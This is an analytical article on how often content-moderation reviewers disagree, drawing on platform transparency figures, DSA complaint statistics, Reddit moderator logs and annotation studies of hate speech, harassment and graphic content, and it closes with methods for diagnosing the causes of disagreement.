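Meta has reported that changes in how reviewers label content can alter a published statistic. It estimates prevalence, the share of content seen by users that breaks a policy, by having people label samples. Late in 2025 the estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from between 0.06% and 0.07% to between 0.09% and 0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affected how people labelled the samples. If that is right, these changes raised the estimate by roughly half. In 2017, Osofsky had described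 nudity as fairly easy to spot.

### Error rates and complaints under European law

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish indicators of accuracy and the possible error rate of their "automated means", as quoted in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026). A later regulation requires accuracy, precision and recall (the share of all violating content that the system caught), also for automatic removals. A platform can satisfy both without publishing an error rate for its human reviewers.

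Facebook's report gives an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that the company later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. For ordinary content on Facebook, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7%. The rate for every language is above the combined figure, probably because that figure also covers account closures, which were far more numerous and which Facebook seldom reversed. Meta cautions that not all reversals are errors and that not all errors get reversed. TikTok uses a different measure, the share of automated decisions that later checks confirmed, which was 97.6% according to Global Dating Insights, a trade publication.

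The complaint figures in the same Facebook report come closer to human disagreement, because people as well as software made the original decisions.

| Facebook in the EU, January to June 2025 | Removals | Made by software | Complaints | Restored | Restored per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% | 312,166 | 54,020 | 17 |
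| Violent and graphic content | 26,177 | 44% | 9,319 | 2,069 | 22 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% | 396,344 | 218,366 | 55 |

Some complaints and restorations concern posts that Facebook removed before January, so the last column is approximate. Even exact figures wouldn't show that reviewers apply the hate speech rules more reliably than the nudity rules. The first decisions on hate speech may have been better, but it may also be that people who post hateful content complain even when they have no case, or that the second reviewer defers more readily to the first. The nudity figure largely reflects software errors. Bullying and harassment is the only row where people made most of the first decisions, so its 17% comes closest of the four to measuring how often one person overruled another.

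The restoration rate also depends on the denominator. The 22,804 restored posts are 12% of the complaints about hateful conduct but about 2.5% of the removals.

When several people notify Facebook that the same content is illegal, a reviewer decides once and Meta applies that decision to the duplicates "to avoid conflicting decisions". This is a sensible way to treat users, but nobody can learn from those notices whether a second reviewer would have agreed.

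According to Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026), users across all platforms contested 165 million moderation decisions through internal procedures in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. The total includes account suspensions and reduced visibility as well as removals.

### Outsiders applying the platforms' rules

The DSA also lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, judges whether a platform's decision was consistent with the platform's own policies, so its staff are in effect second reviewers. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), staff examined the content in 2,907 cases between April 2025 and March 2026 and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of them (59%).

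In another 7,378 cases, the platform didn't supply the content, so the Centre found for the user by default without anyone judging the post. Including these cases would raise the users' success rate to 88%, but that figure would mostly reflect how often platforms failed to supply the content.

| Overturned after the Centre reviewed the content | Posts the platform had removed | Posts the platform had left up |
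|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 35 of 77 (45%) | 1,006 of 1,433 (70%) |
| Harassment and bullying | 17 of 40 (43%) | 29 of 79 (37%) |
| Violent and graphic content | 6 of 14 (43%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |

Most of these samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 18 runs from about 31% to 78%, so the table isn't enough to rank the three policies. The hate speech figure for posts left up is based on far more cases, but campaigners chose many of them. Three civil society organisations, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the disputes in which the Centre reviewed content that platforms had left up. The Centre overturned 68% of those decisions, and 84% in the disputes that the Slovak group brought.

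Some of these cases hardly count as disagreements between reviewers. According to Appeals Centre Europe, most of the Slovak disputes concerned hate speech that the platforms' filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed, like the six unjudged items in ProPublica's test. Another organisation submitted racist Instagram comments posted around a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, many of which compared black players to monkeys. The Centre overturned Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed. Meta's policy explicitly forbids such comparisons, so the more likely explanation is that nobody applied the rule.

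In other cases the Centre and the platform may read the rule differently, and the Centre's decisions are not binding. It told platforms of more than 1,000 decisions in the three organisations' cases and knows of only a handful that they carried out. They rejected the others or didn't reply. An overturned decision is therefore a disagreement between two institutions, and it counts as an error only if the Centre's label is taken as the reference.

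When people complained that Facebook had left up content they had reported, the company removed it about 10% of the time in the first half of 2025. The Centre found against Facebook in 55% of its disputes about content left up. Facebook and the Centre used different reviewers and also judged different posts, and the published figures don't show how much of the gap comes from each difference.

### Disputes among Reddit's volunteers

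Reddit's moderation logs are a rare public record of moderators overruling one another. Volunteers moderate the site's communities, called subreddits, and some subreddits publish every action their moderators take. For *The Gray Area* (2026), Alipour, Phadke and colleagues collected five years of logs from 24 of these subreddits, mostly political or controversial ones such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism. The logs contain 4,272,178 approvals and removals that 783 people and 67 bots made on about 3.7 million comments. The researchers discarded everything after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, in case language models had changed how people moderate.

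The paper calls a case disputed if at least two moderators took opposing actions on the same comment. Disputed cases account for 578,251 actions, or 13.54% of the total. The paper describes this as one in seven cases, but the figure is a share of actions. Since each disputed case involves at least two actions, there can be at most about 289,000 such cases, or about 8% of the comments.

Most of these disputes are between a person and a bot, but the paper's two breakdowns of them seem to conflict. In one, 53.86% of the disputed material involves only human moderators. In the other, which sorts cases by who acted first and last, 87.00% begin with a bot and end with a person. Only 7.79% begin and end with a person, so no more than 8% can involve only humans.

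The most likely explanation is that 53.86% is the share of actions that people took, because the percentage comes from dividing 311,465 by the 578,251 actions. In the typical dispute, a bot removes a comment and a person restores it, so each takes one action. The few disputes between people would raise the human share to slightly more than half. If this explanation is right, 7.79% is the figure to use for disagreement between people. That percentage of the maximum of 289,000 disputed cases is about 22,500 comments, or 0.6% of all comments in the logs.

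Moderators wouldn't necessarily agree on the other 99.4%. The logs average about 1.15 actions per comment, so more than four in five comments got only one, and a comment that nobody looks at again can't become disputed. Second moderators also knew the first moderator's decision. Some will have acted because they objected to it, and others may have deferred to it and done nothing. *Venire* (2024) describes a machine-learning tool that recommends cases for panel review, and the Reddit moderators its designers interviewed expected it to reveal disagreements that would otherwise be missed.

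Moderators or bots gave an interpretable reason for 594,000 of the comments. After excluding reviews of whole discussion threads, Alipour and colleagues compared the reasons in disputed and undisputed cases. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech (9% of disputed cases), harassment (7%) and brigading (8%), in which users of one subreddit disrupt another, were also overrepresented in disputes. So were suicide and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). Spam, links and formatting errors were more common among undisputed cases. These percentages are shares of disputed or undisputed cases, so they don't give the probability that moderators will disagree about a given hateful comment.

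Crude filters may partly explain why hate speech is on that list. A bot removed a comment about body fat because its author used the word "europoor" to describe themselves, and the word was on a list of racist terms. Another bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a ban on transgender topics matched the letters "tren". A person who restores such a comment is overruling a keyword match, not another reviewer's reading of the policy.

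The researchers also tested how well a trained language model could predict the final decision from a comment's text. Decisions disputed among people were harder to predict than undisputed human decisions, while those in disputes involving bots were easier. This supports treating the two kinds of dispute as different. Human disputes appear to concern comments whose wording doesn't settle the decision, and most bot disputes look like routine corrections.

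Human moderators who reversed a colleague's action were on average 51 days more senior than that colleague (95% confidence interval 37 to 65 days), across 11,587 pairs of opposing actions. The researchers could establish joining dates for only 465 of the 783 human moderators. They interpret the gap as experts correcting less experienced colleagues, but it could equally reflect authority, if newer volunteers hesitate to overrule established ones. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it treats the last action as correct and doesn't independently check whether the senior moderator was right. The gap is also small for a group whose joining dates span 13 years.

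### Why the figures don't fit on one scale

The decisions of the two reviewers in the earlier worked example can produce almost any of these percentages. Both reviewers judge the same 1,000 posts, and each removes 100, with 60 removals in common. Here, the second reviewer's labels are the reference labels, and the first reviewer's verdicts take effect. The numbers of complaints and repeat reviews below are invented.

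| What someone counts | Result | Similar published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on which the two labels differ | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | None of those above |
| Removals that were wrong | 40 of 100 (40%) | Meta's precision, which would be 60% |
| Wrong removals as a share of all posts | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | Meta's statement that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content |
| Removals reversed after 25 authors complain, 15 of them rightly | 15 of 25 (60%) | Facebook's complaint figures |
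| Posts left up that campaigners choose to dispute, 16 of them rightly | 16 of 20 (80%) | Appeals Centre Europe; most of the journalists' cases |
| Verdicts reversed because a colleague happened to look again | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | Reddit's logs |

The reviewers behave identically in every row. Converting one percentage into another would require knowing how many posts reviewers saw, which ones people contested and how often software made the first decision. Platforms publish only some of this information. Comparing the Appeals Centre's 70% for hate speech with Meta's 9% of mistaken removals would mostly compare posts that campaigners chose with a sample that Meta drew from all its removals.

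Meta may already have something like the figure missing from the first row. When two people label the same item in a precision sample, the share of items that need a third person is a disagreement rate, provided neither of the first two sees the other's answer. Meta's explanation of precision doesn't include that share. Precision samples contain only content that Meta acted on, so the company would also need to have two people label its prevalence samples, which come from everything users see.

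## What controlled studies of hate speech, harassment and graphic content show

Meta hasn't published how often two of its reviewers disagree about a random post, but researchers have measured something similar for Twitter, now X. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had 36 trained reviewers, none of them Twitter staff, apply the platform's hate speech policy to 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Nobody had complained about the tweets, and each reviewer judged them independently, so the results avoid two problems that make most platform records unreliable.

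### Hate speech on an ordinary day

The researchers sampled 45,000 tweets for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where people mostly tweet in English. Two-thirds of each sample was random, and the rest favoured tweets that had quickly attracted likes, replies and shares. Three native or near-native speakers read the text of each tweet and labelled it hate, offensive or neutral. Tweets counted as hate if they attacked a protected group or incited violence against it, and as offensive if they contained abuse or profanity without such a target, which Twitter's policy allowed. To catch inattention, the researchers hid four known positives in each batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the whole batch back to any reviewer who missed them.

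Fleiss' kappa for the three-way choice was 0.50 across all samples. The table gives it for each sample, along with kappas for three other questions the researchers asked.

| | Hate, offensive or neutral | Violent or non-violent hate | Adult content or not | Scam or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| English | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| French | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
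| German | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Indonesian | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Portuguese | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Spanish | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Turkish | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| India | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Kenya | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Nigeria | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| United States | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.25 |

The first column mostly measures whether people agree on what is offensive. With several categories, Fleiss' kappa is an average of the kappas for each category against the rest, weighted heavily toward common categories. Only 0.29% of tweets were hateful. If reviewers called 5% of tweets offensive and 0.3% hateful, agreement about hate would make up about 3% of the average, so it could be much better or much worse than 0.50 with little effect on the overall figure. A policy team would want the kappa for hate against everything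 else, because that distinction determines whether a tweet breaks the rule.

Reviewers agreed less on English tweets from anywhere (kappa 0.42) than on tweets from a single English-speaking country (0.51 to 0.64). Tonneau and colleagues tried to include people from different regions or dialect communities in each language team, so the three reviewers of worldwide English may have had less in common than three reviewers of tweets from India. The worldwide tweets also came from more places. Spanish and Portuguese, which people speak on several continents, have the lowest kappas, while German and Turkish have two of the highest. Indonesian doesn't fit this pattern, and the study can't separate the effect of the reviewers from the effect of the tweets.

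A majority of the three reviewers set the provisional label. The first author then checked every tweet that any of them had called hateful and corrected some labels to match the policy. The published labels for hate therefore partly reflect one person's reading of the policy, as do the reference labels that platforms use.

Earlier studies of abusive language often reported lower kappas and alphas. *Introducing CAD* (Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) lists results from 2017 to 2020 that include 0.17, 0.45 and 0.54. These studies used different definitions and different mixtures of posts, so comparing them with the 0.50 from 2026 doesn't show whether agreement has improved.

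### Violent hate, adult content and scams

Two reviewers decided whether the hate was violent in about 2,000 tweets that a majority had called hateful. Violent hate meant an explicit call for physical harm or extermination, or a direct threat. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.67 across the languages and 0.49 across the four countries. The question is fairly concrete, and the earlier vote had removed tweets in which most reviewers saw no hate. The samples are small, from 84 tweets in Indonesian to 314 in French, so the ranking of languages means little. Reviewers of American tweets had one of the highest kappas on the three-way choice but the lowest on violence.

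The comparison between adult content and scams is cleaner because three reviewers judged the same 300,000 tweets for both. Raw agreement exceeded 97% for each, but average kappa across the languages was 0.71 for adult content and 0.25 for scams.

For a rare label, kappa is roughly the chance that a second reviewer applies the label to a post the first reviewer gave it to. If one reviewer labeled a tweet adult content, another would therefore have agreed about 72% of the time, compared with only about 26% for the scam label.

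Tonneau and colleagues explain that scams are rarer and harder to label consistently. The codebook defines a scam as an attempt to deceive people for gain. Someone reading a tweet can see whether it contains sexually explicit language, but can't see whether the prize in a prize draw exists.

Five months later, scam tweets had nonetheless disappeared from Twitter at a rate 29 percentage points above that of neutral tweets, compared with 17 points for adult content and no detectable difference for hate. Some users may have deleted their own tweets, but Twitter could probably also use evidence the reviewers lacked, such as an account posting the same link hundreds of times, so a rule can be enforceable even when people reading single tweets agree poorly on how to apply it.

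### Posts about the war in Tigray

Some posts are difficult even for people who know the language well. In *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech*, a 2024 study of Amharic tweets, 11 native speakers who had or were studying for master's degrees labelled 8,300 tweets, with five people labelling each tweet. All five agreed on 39% of them. Full agreement is less likely among five people than between two, though. If each person independently chose the more popular of two labels 83% of the time, all five would agree on 39% of tweets, while any given pair would agree on about 72%.

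The same caution applies to a much-quoted figure from research on the 2020–2022 war in Tigray, a region of northern Ethiopia. *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* (Ali, 2026) summarises the study, which Ali and colleagues at the Distributed AI Research Institute published in 2025 as *The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content*. Seven activists, journalists and former moderators labelled posts about the war. They disagreed on 71% of the posts at first and on 40% after five rounds of discussion.

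Iyer (2025) reports in *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* that the researchers based their codebook on X's policies, including those on hateful conduct, violent speech, harassment and the glorification of violence. The seven reviewers had three weeks to learn it. They then judged 55 posts a week, which took no more than an hour, so they were under much less time pressure than commercial moderators. According to allAfrica's *Ethiopia*, they judged 340 posts in total, drawn from a collection of 5.5 million.

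A disagreement rate of 71% would be very poor for two people choosing between two labels, but it is less surprising for a larger group choosing among several, because one dissenter is enough for a post to count as a disagreement. If seven people judged every post and each chose the most popular label 84% of the time, they would still disagree on about 70% of posts.

The fall to 40% is also ambiguous. The 40% seems more likely to be the initial disagreement on later posts, after the group had learned from discussing earlier ones, than the disagreement left after people had talked the posts over, as Iyer describes it. The group settled on a final label for each disputed post after discussion, and 340 posts at 55 a week makes about six batches, with five meetings to fit between them. Initial disagreement would be the more useful result, because the reviewers would still have labelled the posts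 independently.

*From Granular Grief to Binary Belief* (Rizvi, Morales-Flores and colleagues, 2025), a study of language hostile to autistic people, also found that agreement rose, from worse than chance to moderate. The researchers revised the labelling scheme and held group discussions, so the improvement can't be credited to discussion alone.

The Tigray group's discussions revealed context that some members had missed. According to allAfrica, an annotator who had been in Tigray during the communications blackout didn't recognise an Amharic post saying "Clean the cockroaches" as genocidal. Another, who lived abroad and had been archiving harmful posts, knew that the Ethiopian government and its allies regularly called Tigrayans cockroaches. In this case, time spent on the platforms helped more than being close to the war.

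The annotators also disagreed about the word "Woyane". It means "revolutionary" in Tigrinya, but Eritreans use it for the Tigray People's Liberation Front, a political party. During the war, the government and its allies used the Amharic equivalent to imply that all Tigrayans belonged to the party. Since a party may get less protection than an ethnic group, Ali notes that a reviewer's decision can depend on whose usage they have in mind. The annotators discovered this difference only when they discussed why their labels differed.

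Iyer reports that participants struggled to agree on whether a post was dehumanising at all. They often disagreed with the codebook itself, and some thought it had missed new words for dehumanising particular groups. Part of the 71% may therefore come from people who understood the rule but thought it was wrong.

According to Iyer, 51% of the majority-vote labels differed from those settled by discussion. A dataset's labels can therefore change substantially even when the posts, annotators and policy stay the same. The difference doesn't prove that discussion was right more often, since one confident person can talk the others round, and in some cases one annotator did persuade the rest.

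The researchers also interviewed 15 commercial moderators employed through an outsourcing company (former moderators according to Iyer, current ones according to Ali). The company expected them to know the policy by heart, yet sometimes gave them posts in languages or dialects they didn't speak. It settled disputes by majority vote, so according to the study the larger ethnic or gender group consistently won, whether or not it was right. Moderators could rarely voice disagreement, and the platform's representatives usually made the final decision.

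The study recommends ending harsh penalties for moderators whose accuracy falls below the standard twice in a row, because such penalties discourage knowledgeable people from raising disagreements. If that is correct, high agreement on a commercial team partly reflects moderators guessing what the auditor will say.

### Harassment in conversations

Whether a message is harassment depends on the relationship between the sender and the recipient and on what else the sender has sent. An insult between friends may be a joke, and a polite message can be threatening if it is the twentieth that day. A reviewer who sees only one message has to guess at this context.

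Vidgen and colleagues tried to reduce guesswork in labelling the Contextual Abuse Dataset, a set of 26,550 titles, posts and comments from Reddit. Their reviewers trained for four weeks. Two of them independently read each conversation in order and sorted every entry into categories, including abuse of a person, abuse of an identity, and counter speech, which challenges someone else's abuse. An expert then led a discussion of each disagreement. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.583 for the dataset, which must refer to the labels before those discussions, since each entry had only one agreed label afterwards. This figure covers all the categories, so agreement on personal harassment alone could be higher or lower.

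The reviewers marked context as critical for a third of the abusive entries. Irony also makes comments harder to judge. One comment begins by calling Bernie Sanders "a garbage human being", but the rest makes clear that the commenter is joking. "Orange man bad" looks like an attack on Donald Trump but is used to mock his critics.

Private messages are even harder to label consistently. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025) used Instagram messages donated by 26 teenagers. Seven young adults labeled the messages using detailed written guidelines with definitions and examples. They saw the ten messages before each one they judged, and the second person to judge a message couldn't see the first person's label. They agreed on 97.2% of 14,604 messages, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance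 agreement, was only 0.112.

Those two numbers imply that about 30 messages were flagged by both people and about 410 by only one. If one person thought a message was harassment, there was roughly a 13% chance that the other did too. Lu and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the rarity of harassment and the subjectivity of the task. Rarity explains why 97.2% is unimpressive, but the 410 split verdicts are still a problem for someone who needs to find harassed teenagers.

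Under the guidelines, reviewers were not supposed to read too much into slang, emojis or ordinary quarrels. To judge that, they needed to know how these teenagers normally talk, which ten messages may not show. Software had also removed names and locations to protect privacy, which can make it harder to tell who a message is about. A third person decided when the first two disagreed. After the researchers excluded the donors' own messages, 41 of the remaining 7,528 counted as harassment.

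Showing people more of a conversation can considerably change their judgments. In a 2021 experiment, *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, crowd workers called 18% of tweets abusive when they saw them alone and 10% when they could read what came before. With more than five earlier tweets, the share was 6%. Context can also make an innocent remark look like a threat, but in these conversations it mostly made tweets look harmless.

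The experiment's reported kappa for labels given with context was 0.713, but this version of kappa, like Bennett's S, gives higher values than Fleiss' kappa when few tweets are abusive. The crowd workers agreed on 85.6% of labels, so Fleiss' kappa would have been 0.20 if 10% of the individual labels were "abusive", or about 0.44 if 15% were.

In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), experts marked comments that inappropriately targeted someone. They agreed more about whether a whole branch of a discussion contained such language than about whether an individual comment did. Agreement was consistently poor for targets that fitted none of the named categories, with scores from 0.11 to 0.26 across the groups and levels compared. Reviewers on a platform that removes single comments could therefore agree that a conversation contains an attack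 but disagree about which comment to remove.

Intent may be the hardest of these to judge. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (2025) notes that platform policies often make the author's intention a criterion. Reviewers have to infer it from the words and whatever context they are shown. The codebook for *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) has coders look past the literal wording and treat ironic agreement as disagreement, but this helps only if they notice the irony.

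*Abusive Language Detection in Heterogeneous Contexts* (2021), an older study, reports much better agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 for whether a comment was abusive. The labellers were 17 psychology students, including three graduate students who studied bullying and related subjects, and they could read the preceding comments. They met weekly to discuss their disagreements and guide one another to consensus, which probably helped. They may have come to understand the codebook better, or they may have picked up one another's habits. Having a second group learn the codebook separately would distinguish these explanations, because that group wouldn't have picked up the first group's habits.

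### Graphic violence and sexual content

Comparable figures for trained reviewers judging gore, self-harm or sexual images under a written policy are hard to find. Tonneau and colleagues had people read only text, so their 0.71 for adult content concerns sexual language, and their violence question concerns threats and calls for violence. Neither result shows whether two people would make the same decision about a photograph of a corpse. The nearest published figure for images may be a kappa of 0.15 that Vidgen and colleagues cite from a 2020 dataset of hateful memes, but it concerns whether the memes are hateful, not how graphic they are.

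Even in text, agreement on sexual content varied widely, with a kappa of 0.92 for Turkish but 0.37 in Kenya and 0.34 in Nigeria. Ali writes that moderators typically don't need contextual expertise to identify sexual content, which fits the Turkish result but not the other two. The codebook included "strongly suggestive" material as well as pornography, and people may disagree about what counts as strongly suggestive.

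Reviewers applying a graphic content policy usually have to interpret what they see as well as recognize it. A platform might, for example, remove the most severe footage of injuries, put milder footage behind a warning, and make an exception for people documenting a war crime. Two reviewers watching the same video of a wounded man may both be sure they see blood, but they still have to decide whether the wound is severe enough for removal and whether the person who posted the video was documenting the attack or celebrating it.

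*ConvAbuse* (2021), a study of abusive messages that people sent to three chatbots, suggests that annotators agree less about how severe or direct abuse is than about whether a message is abusive. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was between 0.80 and 0.88 for whether a message was sexual harassment and between 0.64 and 0.71 for whether it was abusive at all. It was 0.42 to 0.46 for severity, even though the calculation gave partial credit for near misses, and 0.19 to 0.33 for whether the abuse was explicit or implied.

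The annotators later relabelled a tenth of the messages. Their answers on whether a message was abusive closely matched their earlier ones, with a kappa of 0.89, but their answers on severity and directness were less consistent. Some of the disagreement about severity therefore comes from annotators changing their own answers over time.

This pattern comes from insults typed to chatbots. It is reasonable to expect the same with images, with good agreement about what is visible and worse agreement about severity and purpose, though a study of images could find otherwise. The complaint records can't settle the question because they combine all these judgments into one verdict, and Appeals Centre Europe examined only 32 posts under this heading. Researchers would need to have trained people answer separate questions about what an image shows, how severe it is and why someone posted it, and then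 report agreement for each.

### Which figures can be compared

| Study | Reviewers | Items | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonneau and colleagues, 2026 | Trained native speakers, three per tweet | 540,000 tweets | Hate, offensive or neutral | Fleiss' kappa 0.50 |
| Same | Two per tweet | About 2,000 hateful tweets | Violent or not | Cohen's kappa 0.65 |
| Same | Three per tweet | 300,000 tweets | Adult content; scams | Fleiss' kappa 0.71; 0.25 (language averages) |
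| Ali and colleagues, 2025 | Seven experts with three weeks' training | 340 posts | Harm under rules based on X's policies | Disagreement on 71%, later 40% |
| Lu and colleagues, 2025 | Seven young adults with written guidelines, two per message | 14,604 private messages | Harassment or not | Cohen's kappa 0.112 |
| Vidgen and colleagues, 2021 | Two per entry, after four weeks' training | 26,550 Reddit entries | Kinds of abuse, counter speech or neutral | Fleiss' kappa 0.583 |
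| *ConvAbuse*, 2021 | Annotators who later relabelled a tenth of the data | Messages to three chatbots | Abusive or not; severity | Alpha 0.64–0.71; 0.42–0.46 |

The safest comparisons are within a study, where the same people judged the same items. Examples are the comparison of adult content with scams and, in *ConvAbuse*, of abuse with severity. The Tigray percentages can't be compared directly with the kappas, because they are the share of posts on which a group disagreed and aren't corrected for chance.

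Comparing kappas between studies can mislead badly, even when both concern abuse, because kappa depends on how common abuse is in the sample. Suppose that 0.5% of the teenagers' messages really were harassment, and that two people each caught 60% of those and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the rest. If their mistakes were independent, kappa would be about 0.11, as Lu and colleagues found. If half of the messages were harassment, the same error rates would give a kappa of about 0.41. Vidgen and colleagues chose communities where they expected abuse, so the choice of material probably explains some of the gap between their kappa of 0.583 and Lu and colleagues' 0.112, apart from any effect of training or conversation length.

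## How to find out why reviewers disagree

Two reviewers might disagree about "Refugees leech off our taxes" for any of several reasons. One may have clicked the wrong button. They may have interpreted the policy differently, because it doesn't settle whether "leech" compares people with animals. If neither could see the comment that the post was answering, both had to guess at the post's tone. One may think the policy is too lenient and be enforcing the rule they would prefer. Either reviewer might also have decided differently on another day.

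The same two conflicting labels can result from any of these causes, but each cause needs a different remedy. A vague clause needs to be rewritten, because retraining reviewers won't make it clearer. If a reviewer can't see the rest of the thread, they need that context, and rewording the policy won't help.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency over time | Give the same reviewer the same post weeks later | Reviewers differ from themselves nearly as often as from each other | More reviews per post |
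| Operational failure | Show reviewers their old verdicts and reasons; plant posts with obvious answers | They reject their own reasoning or miss the obvious answer | Training, clearer instructions |
| Missing context | Show the thread to a random half of reviewers | That half agrees more | Show everyone the thread |
| Policy ambiguity | Ask which clause each reviewer relied on | They cite different clauses, or read one clause differently | Rewrite the clause |
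| Value difference | Compare agreement within and between groups of reviewers | People agree more within their own group than across groups | Decide whose view the policy adopts |

### Ask the same person again

It makes sense to measure inconsistency first, because it affects the results of the other tests. For *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (2023), Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran asked 30 native German speakers who were fluent in English whether 96 online comments were hateful. Half the comments were in English and half in German translation. Participants were given a one-sentence definition and two examples. Between two and eight weeks later, they judged the same comments again, half of them now in the other language. Twenty-eight people finished both rounds, and the researchers kept the 22 who had also labelled every planted, clear-cut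 test item correctly.

On average, these people repeated their own earlier label on 74.5% of comments (Cohen's kappa 0.49), while two different people agreed on 64.2%. The researchers had expected people to be less consistent when the language changed, but self-agreement was 76.9% when it changed and 72.3% when it didn't. Individual self-agreement ranged from 20% to 91.6%. The 20% is odd because someone who tossed a coin in both rounds would match about half the time, and this person had passed every attention check.

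Trained reviewers with a full policy should do better, as the ConvAbuse annotators did when they relabelled messages sent to chatbots. Abercrombie and colleagues attribute that to expertise and closer supervision.

Self-agreement limits how often two reviewers can agree with each other. Suppose two reviewers read a policy identically, but each departs from that reading at random on 15% of posts. If they label the same posts twice, each will repeat their own label on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of posts. They will also agree with each other on 74.5%, because they share the same reading and error rate.

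More generally, let $p$ be the probability that one reviewer removes a given post on any given day, and $q$ the probability that the other does. The first reviewer's self-agreement is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and the two agree with each other with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. A little algebra gives

$$\text{average self-agreement} - \text{agreement between the two} = (p-q)^2$$

When two reviewers judge the same items twice, their expected rate of agreement with each other can't exceed the average of their expected rates of agreement with themselves. The gap depends on the squared differences between their probabilities of choosing each label, so it can't be negative. This assumes that they have forgotten their first answers and that their standards haven't shifted between rounds.

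In the bilingual experiment, people disagreed with each other on 35.8% of comments and with themselves on 25.5%. On those assumptions, inconsistency accounts for about 70% of the disagreement between people, and lasting differences between them account for the other 30%, or about 10 percentage points.

Some of the inconsistency probably comes from the comment or the definition rather than from carelessness, because people tended to contradict themselves on the same comments on which they disagreed with others (a correlation of 0.62). Pooling several people's labels helps whatever the cause. The majority label stayed the same on 88.4% of comments, although a stable label can still be wrong.

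Low self-agreement is a reason to look more closely at an item, but for now it does not show why reviewers disagree about it. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, proposed that an item is subjective if people stick to their own answers but differ from each other, and ambiguous or difficult if they also change their own answers. Sixteen crowd workers labelled 200 items from four language tasks twice, two weeks apart. Two researchers then read items and tried to classify them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. On the offensive-language items, the kappa between the two researchers was only 0.26, and the final classifications had no detectable relationship with the crowd workers' agreement rates. With 50 items per task, the experiment could have missed a modest relationship.

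### Separate slips from misreadings

A reviewer who made a slip should reject the verdict on seeing it again. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 reasons made sense, without knowing who wrote it. They rejected 11% of their own reasons. Removing the labels that annotators no longer supported when they reviewed their own work raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50.

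The annotators read one another's reasons at the same time, so some may have changed their minds rather than spotted a mistake. A platform could first show reviewers only their own verdict and reason, then repeat the test with their colleagues' reasons added.

Misunderstandings are harder to catch than slips, because a reviewer who has misread the instructions will make the same mistake next month and score very well on self-agreement. To find these reviewers, a team needs test posts on which the correct reading and the likely misreading give opposite answers. For example, if reviewers are supposed to judge a chatbot's reply, the test should include vile user messages that receive harmless replies.

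Checking reviewers against an expert also catches misunderstandings, but it penalises people who hold a defensible minority view. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) studies annotators who choose between chatbot answers. It finds that repeated items are often a better check on their effort than comparison with an expert, especially where opinion is almost evenly divided.

### Add the missing context

Some posts can't be judged from their words alone. *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* (2017) quotes a Fox News reader's comment, "Just remember no trabjo no cervesa", which is misspelled Spanish for "no work, no beer". The comment appeared under a story about states restoring work requirements for food stamps, where it implies that Latino immigrants abuse the program. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) points out that when a post uses a slur that its targets have reclaimed,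 a reviewer needs to know who wrote it.

*Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022) gives two examples of comments that annotators judged differently alone and in context. They called the first neutral when it appeared alone, but hateful when it appeared below the comment it replied to. They called the second hateful when it appeared alone, but in context they recognised that it was challenging someone else's hate.

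To test whether missing context causes disagreement, one group of reviewers can judge the same posts again with the thread shown, while a second group judges them again without it. The second group is needed because some verdicts may change on a second look even without the thread. The test should compare how often reviewers agree in each group, rather than how many verdicts change, because context could make everyone more lenient, as it did in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, without making them agree more often.

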